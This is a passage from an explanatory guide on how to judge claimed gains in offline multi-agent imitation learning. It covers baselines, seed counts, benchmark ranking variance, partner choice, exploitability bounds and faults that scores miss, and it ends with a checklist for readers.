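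EV2BC's average of 20.3 in 3s_vs_5z is above the nominal maximum, so its agents must have earned some reward from regrown shields. This could be harmless, because stalkers lose to zealots at close range and have to retreat, shoot and retreat again for at least 100 steps, which gives shields time to recover even if the team is trying to win. But if the demonstrators were trained on the usual reward, some of the later ones may have learned to let shields regrow for extra reward. Those demonstrators would have raised their teams' scores, and EV2BC would have picked them as the best agents to imitate. The win rates of the EV2BC and Group-BC teams would show whether the higher score also meant more wins.

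## Judging whether a reported advantage is real

How far to trust EV2BC's reported advantages depends on how well the researchers implemented the baselines, which partners the policy played with, and what the score did not measure.

### Are the baselines sound?

Formanek and colleagues examined five papers on offline multi-agent reinforcement learning from leading venues, including the one that introduced OMAR. Each paper claimed to improve on "multi-agent CQL", though the abbreviations varied. CQL is conservative Q-learning, the source of OMAR's penalty on actions that the data don't support. It was designed for a single agent, and researchers can extend it to several in different ways. One paper built its version on MADDPG, in which each agent's critic also takes the other agents' actions as input. Others combined the agents' value estimates into one for the team. Only one of the five papers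 came with the full code for its version.

Formanek and colleagues tested whether it matters which version of multi-agent CQL is used by training two plausible versions on medium-quality recordings of three StarCraft battles. The version based on MADDPG did better on 8m, while one that combined the agents' estimates did better on 5m_vs_6m. On either map, a new method could beat "multi-agent CQL" more easily if its designers happened to compare it with the weaker version.

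Formanek and colleagues then trained simple baselines on the available datasets from the earlier papers and compared the results with the published scores. For discrete actions, they used plain cloning and a form of CQL in which each agent learns independently. For continuous actions, they used MADDPG with CQL and a reinforcement learning method with a cloning term in its loss. On 35 of 47 datasets, the better of the two baselines matched or beat the best published result. Taking the better of two noisy results slightly overstates their performance, but the team did not tune the baselines for individual datasets, and MADDPG with CQL had done poorly when earlier papers used it as a baseline.

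OMAR's designers released code only for continuous actions, so anyone who runs it in Overcooked, which has six discrete actions, presumably has to write part of it. Pang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also give OMAR an average score of −612 on 12 datasets of simulated robots controlled by several agents, compared with 2,368 for a baseline they call MA-CQL. OMAR is conservative Q-learning with an added search for better actions, so a gap this large suggests unsuitable settings or a faulty implementation. The same could be true of its low scores in Overcooked, which makes EV2BC's lead over OMAR less informative than its lead over Group-BC.

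Formanek and colleagues proposed a protocol for future comparisons:

- Test on at least two or three environments, with three or four scenarios in each, and on datasets of different quality.
- Compare with at least three or four relevant baselines, usually including behavioural cloning, and release the code for any new baseline as well as for the new method.
- Give every algorithm the same fixed number of training updates in a given environment.
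- Repeat each run with ten random seeds, and play 32 episodes at each evaluation.
- Report the result at the end of training with its standard deviation, and test whether the differences are statistically significant.

Results on medium-quality recordings of 8m illustrate the need for a fixed training budget. After 25,000 updates, a version of CQL was ahead of cloning. Its performance then deteriorated, and after 50,000 updates cloning was ahead. A researcher could truthfully report either ranking by choosing when to stop. Regular test games would show the best time to stop, but someone who has only recordings can't play them, so under the protocol, test games can't influence training.

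The number of seeds determines how small a difference a study can detect. If two methods vary equally between runs, a difference is significant on the usual t-test with five runs per method only when it exceeds about 1.5 standard deviations. With ten runs per method, the threshold is about 0.9. EV2BC's lead over Group-BC on human players in Cramped Room is about 1.2 standard deviations, so the same figures would be significant with ten runs but aren't with five.

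More episodes per evaluation also reduce noise. For a policy that wins half its battles, the standard error of the measured win rate falls from 16 percentage points over 10 episodes to 9 points over 32.

### Has practice improved since 2024?

Evaluation practice has improved in some ways, judging by Pang and colleagues' April 2026 paper. They used publicly available datasets from a shared library, tested on three benchmarks and included four versions of behavioural cloning. But they ran six seeds and evaluated each policy on only ten episodes. They also put the highest average in each row in bold, even when the lead could easily be due to chance. For example, on good recordings of 5m_vs_6m, the top method scored 18.6 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the runner-up scored 17.7. Most of the five papers that Formanek and colleagues examined used five seeds, and Bui and colleagues used four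 in 2025, so not everyone follows the recommendation to use ten seeds.

Pang and colleagues' results also show that "behavioural cloning" can be as ambiguous a name as "multi-agent CQL". Their four clones differ in how the network represents action probabilities. The simplest uses a normal distribution, and the others use the kinds of generative models that produce images. The table shows average returns in StarCraft.

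| Recordings | Simplest clone | Best of the other three clones | Best method overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m, good | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.7 |
| 8m, medium | 10.7 | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| 8m, poor | 5.3 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| 2s3z, good | 18.2 | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| 2s3z, medium | 12.3 | 15.1 | 18.1 |
| 2s3z, poor | 6.7 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

On the medium recordings of 8m, a different kind of clone, using no filtering or rewards, scored eight points more than the simplest one. A method that beat the simplest clone by seven points would therefore still score less than this other clone. The more complex clones don't always score higher, though, and in one large battle from SMACv2 all three scored lower than the simplest.

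For a filter such as EV2BC, the type of network matters less if every clone in the comparison uses the same one. But a filter that helps a weak network may do little for a strong one. In Mandlekar and colleagues' robot experiments, adding data from the worse operators hurt clones without memory but helped clones with memory on the same task.

### Would other benchmarks give the same ranking?

Even sound baselines may rank differently on other tasks. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, measured how often this happens. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU hours, and tried about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. The tasks were robot control, navigation and Atari games, all with a single agent, so the figures may not apply exactly to multi-agent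 settings.

A few extreme scores can distort an average over many tasks, so Omi and colleagues used two other summaries. The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from the demonstrator's score, with no credit for exceeding it. Suppose a method scores 0.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 5.0 on four tasks, where 1 is the demonstrator's level. Its mean is 1.75, which looks far better than the demonstrator, but its interquartile mean is 0.95 and its optimality gap is 0.25. Similarly, an average of EV2BC's relative gains over all 15 settings would mostly reflect the huge gains in Tragedy of the Commons.

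Omi and colleagues then drew random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets and checked which algorithm came first. With ten datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both summaries in 24.7 per cent of draws. This happened in 15.5 per cent of draws with 20 datasets and about 10 per cent with 25. They also searched 8,000 random subsets and found, for each of three algorithms, a set of 10 to 12 datasets on which it clearly won. Published comparisons often use about that many datasets, so a researcher who chose tasks selectively could make any of those three algorithms look best.

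These percentages depend on how close the leading algorithms are. A different choice of pool sizes or scores would not easily reverse EV2BC's large lead in Tragedy of the Commons, but it could more easily reverse its smaller leads. The 15 settings also come from only three environments, so they are less varied than 15 separate tasks would be.

The source of the recordings also affected the ranking. Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by whether the demonstrators were people, scripts, clones, reinforcement learning policies, or a mixture of such policies and planners. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Between sources, $\tau$ averaged about 0.17, so two algorithms kept the same order only about 58 per cent of the time. For random groups of datasets of the same sizes, it was 0.26, or 63 per cent. Results with simulated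 cooks are therefore weak evidence about human cooks, and EV2BC's lead shrank considerably when the demonstrators were people.

Tuning also had a large effect. In 92 per cent of algorithm and dataset combinations, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two varied about equally. Running ten seeds therefore doesn't help much if the researcher tuned the new method carefully but ran the baseline with default settings. Omi and colleagues suggest trying 25 to 50 settings per algorithm as a practical compromise, although rankings in continuous control kept changing after the scores had levelled off.

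Careful tuning helped cloning in particular. Earlier comparisons often placed it near the bottom, but after tuning it was near the middle in continuous control. On Atari, cloning only the highest-scoring trajectories did best of the five algorithms tested, and plain cloning came second. The first of these is the single-agent counterpart of Group-BC, so a new selection method has to beat Group-BC when it is well tuned, including its threshold.

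### Who are the partners?

A policy's score in a cooperative game also depends on its partner. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games, one competitive and one cooperative. In both, a program chooses its move as if the human will play perfectly, and the human then makes a mistake. In the competitive game, the program gets 7 points instead of the 3 it would have earned against perfect play. In the cooperative game, the move would have earned 8 with a perfect partner, but both players get 1. A program that has only practised with copies of itself can therefore do well against people in Go and still be a poor teammate.

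To measure the effect in Overcooked, they used one of their clones as a stand-in for a human partner, or *proxy*, and paired it with four kinds of agent:

- agents trained by reinforcement learning with copies of themselves, known as *self-play*
- agents trained with a changing population of other learning agents
- a second clone, trained on the other half of the human games
- agents trained by reinforcement learning to play with that second clone

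The self-play agents scored far lower with the proxy than with their own copies, and training with a population didn't fix this. The agents trained with the clone scored highest with the proxy, and the clone itself usually scored between them and the self-play agents.

The proxy's own mistakes explain only part of the drop. Carroll and colleagues also trained agents directly with the proxy, and these scored far higher with it than the self-play agents did. The self-play agents had learned habits that only their own copies shared. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, they used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top pot, where nobody was making any.

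The experiment favours agents that learned from the clone, because the clone and the proxy are the same kind of network trained on games from the same group of players. Carroll and colleagues therefore recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained with the clone did better than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The plain clone wasn't part of this study, so its middle ranking has been shown only with the proxy as partner.

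Franzmeyer and colleagues tested every policy with copies of itself. This test is appropriate if one company's cars will have a junction to themselves, but it can mislead in either direction if they will share the junction with people. In the narrow lane where half the drivers keep left and half keep right, cloning only those who keep left doubles the score with a copy, from 0.5 to 1. But with a randomly chosen human driver, this clone and a clone of everyone both score 0.5. Conversely, a clone that always yields may get stuck with its own copy but would be easy for people to drive with.

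A researcher with a simulator can easily add more informative pairings. Five training runs give ten pairs of different policies, which would reveal habits that arose by chance during training. This test would miss habits that come from the selected demonstrators, since all five runs learn from the same people. To detect those, the researcher needs partners from outside the selection, such as clones of held-out demonstrators. Simulated demonstrators can play again, so Franzmeyer and colleagues could pair each policy with the original cooks or StarCraft agents.

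### When partners can change their behaviour

A fixed set of partners still can't show what happens when the others adapt to the policy. In 2024, Tang, Swamy and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, distinguished two ways of comparing a learned policy with its demonstrators. The *value gap* is the difference in reward when everyone behaves as expected. *Regret* measures how much an agent could gain by behaving differently while the others carry on as before:

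$$R(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi}\big[\,J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma)\,\big].$$

Here $J_i(\sigma)$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward if everyone follows the joint policy $\sigma$, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi)$ is its reward if it alone departs from $\sigma$ as $\phi$ describes. In Tang and colleagues' example, a navigation app recommends routes to many drivers. If everyone obeys, a small value gap is enough. But a busy driver who is sent on a longer route may ignore the app, and regret measures how much a driver could gain by doing so.

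The two can differ, as a small game shows. Two players share all rewards and start in a state where the demonstrators both choose action 1, after which nobody earns anything for the rest of the game. If the first player chooses action 2 instead, the game moves to a state that never appears in the recordings. The demonstrators would both choose action 3 there, and the first player could not gain by deviating again.

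The clone has no data on the side state, so suppose it chooses action 1 there. If the first player now deviates by choosing action 2 a second time, the game enters a branch where that player gets 1 point at almost every remaining step. In a game of $H$ steps, the clone's regret is $H-2$, while the demonstrators' regret is zero. With 100 steps, the first player could gain 98 points by deviating, even though the clone copies the demonstrators perfectly in every state they visited. The value gap is zero, and even unlimited recordings of the same behaviour wouldn't reveal the problem.

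In this game a deviation helps both players, but on a road it can help one driver at the expense of another. Suppose the recorded drivers take turns where two lanes merge, because other drivers would close the gap on anyone who tried to push in. Since nobody tries, the recordings never show a driver closing a gap. The clone may brake whenever another car pushes in, and once people notice this, they have a reason to push in every time.

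If some recorded drivers push in, EV2BC keeps the careful drivers' responses to them, while Group-BC may discard those episodes entirely. EV2BC's clones might therefore be harder to exploit, but Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test this.

Selection can also make exploitation more profitable. In Tragedy of the Commons, if the score is the final pool, the agents with the highest Exchange Values are likely to be those that take the least. If three agents each take 5 units per step, one could switch to 30 and gain an extra 450 units over 18 steps without emptying the pool, and the group's high score depends on no agent doing this.

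### How exploitable clones can be

Researchers have since worked out how much data a clone needs before others can't exploit it. They measure exploitability by the *Nash gap*, which is based on how much a player could gain by switching to its best response while the others keep to the learned policy. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, considered two players with opposite interests and demonstrators who are at such an equilibrium. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a clone trained on $N$ trajectories has a Nash gap of at most

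$$C\cdot\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|\,\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The important quantity is $C$. It compares how often a player who uses its best response to the clone would bring about each state, if it played against the original demonstrator, with how often that state occurs in the data. If exploiters head for states that are rare in the recordings, $C$ is large. A value of $C$ that is 50 times larger requires 2,500 times as many trajectories for the same guarantee. If they head for a state that is missing altogether, $C$ is infinite and the bound says nothing.

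A better offline algorithm can't remove this dependence on the data. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a three-state game. The second player chooses between a state where nothing happens and one where the two play a version of matching pennies. The demonstrator in the first player's position would win at matching pennies on average, so a sensible opponent avoids that state and the recordings contain no examples of it. An opponent of the learned policy can gain by going there, because the learner doesn't know how to play. Any method that learns from recordings alone has a Nash gap of at least $(H-1)/60$ on some game of this kind, however many recordings it has.

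An expert who can answer questions can solve the problem by saying what to do in the states missing from the data. The guarantee for Freihaut and colleagues' first efficient algorithm of this kind requires about 256 times as many queries to halve the permitted error. The guarantee for their later algorithm requires only four times as many. Neither algorithm works with recordings of anonymous people, who can't be queried.

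Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, identified a case in which cloning is safe. If each demonstrator's strategy is the best one whatever the others do, the Nash gap is at most

$$\frac{2n\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of players and $\epsilon$ is the clone's average error in the demonstrators' own states. With two players, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.4 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 20. Stopping at a red light may come close to such a strategy. Merging doesn't, because the best action depends on whether the other driver gives way.

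They also showed that matching only how often each state occurs isn't enough, even when the recordings cover every state. In their example, the learned policy visits each state as often as the demonstrators do but takes different actions, and it earns −1 per step while the demonstrators average two thirds. Methods such as SMODICE, which match only states, may have the same problem.

All these results concern worst cases, and most assume that the demonstrators play an equilibrium, which ordinary drivers and cooks may not do. Regret is also irrelevant in some settings. In a StarCraft battle, for example, one program controls the whole team and the enemy follows fixed rules, so no other agent can adapt to exploit the clones. When others can adapt, a researcher with a simulator can freeze the clones and train one new agent to gain as much as possible from them. That agent's gain is a lower limit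 on what the best possible opponent could gain.

### Faults that the score leaves out

The score doesn't count some faults that cause harm even without an opponent. In one of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, an agent trained by reinforcement learning left most of the hard work to its partner. Both players receive the same team reward, so that reward alone couldn't reveal the imbalance. In the StarCraft comparison, agents may have earned extra reward by letting enemy shields recover.

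Selection makes such a fault more common if the fault is associated with a high score. Suppose 20 of 100 drivers follow the car in front too closely, and the score measures only how quickly a group gets through the junction. If 16 of those 20 drivers are in the faster half, a filter that keeps this half raises their share from 20 to 32 per cent. The filtered clone then scores higher than the plain clone but is more dangerous.

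A test can also miss rare faults, even if its metric would count them. A policy that causes a serious accident in one episode out of 200 has a 20 per cent chance of causing none in 320 test episodes, the total for ten seeds with 32 episodes each. With 60 episodes, as in Pang and colleagues' tests, the chance is 74 per cent. Longer tests help, but starting episodes in dangerous situations, as Knott and colleagues did for Overcooked, is more efficient.

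### A checklist for readers

- Do the researchers say exactly which version of each baseline they used, and did they tune it as thoroughly as their own method?
- Did they include a good clone of all the data and a clone of the high-scoring groups with a well-chosen threshold?
- Did they fix the length of training in advance, and is the lead large compared with the variation between runs?
- Does the lead hold across several environments and for recordings of people as well as programs?
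- Did the policy play only with its own copies, or also with the kind of partners it would meet in use?
- Could others gain by changing their behaviour, and did anyone train an agent to try?
- Which kinds of harm would leave the score unchanged, and did the researchers measure them separately?
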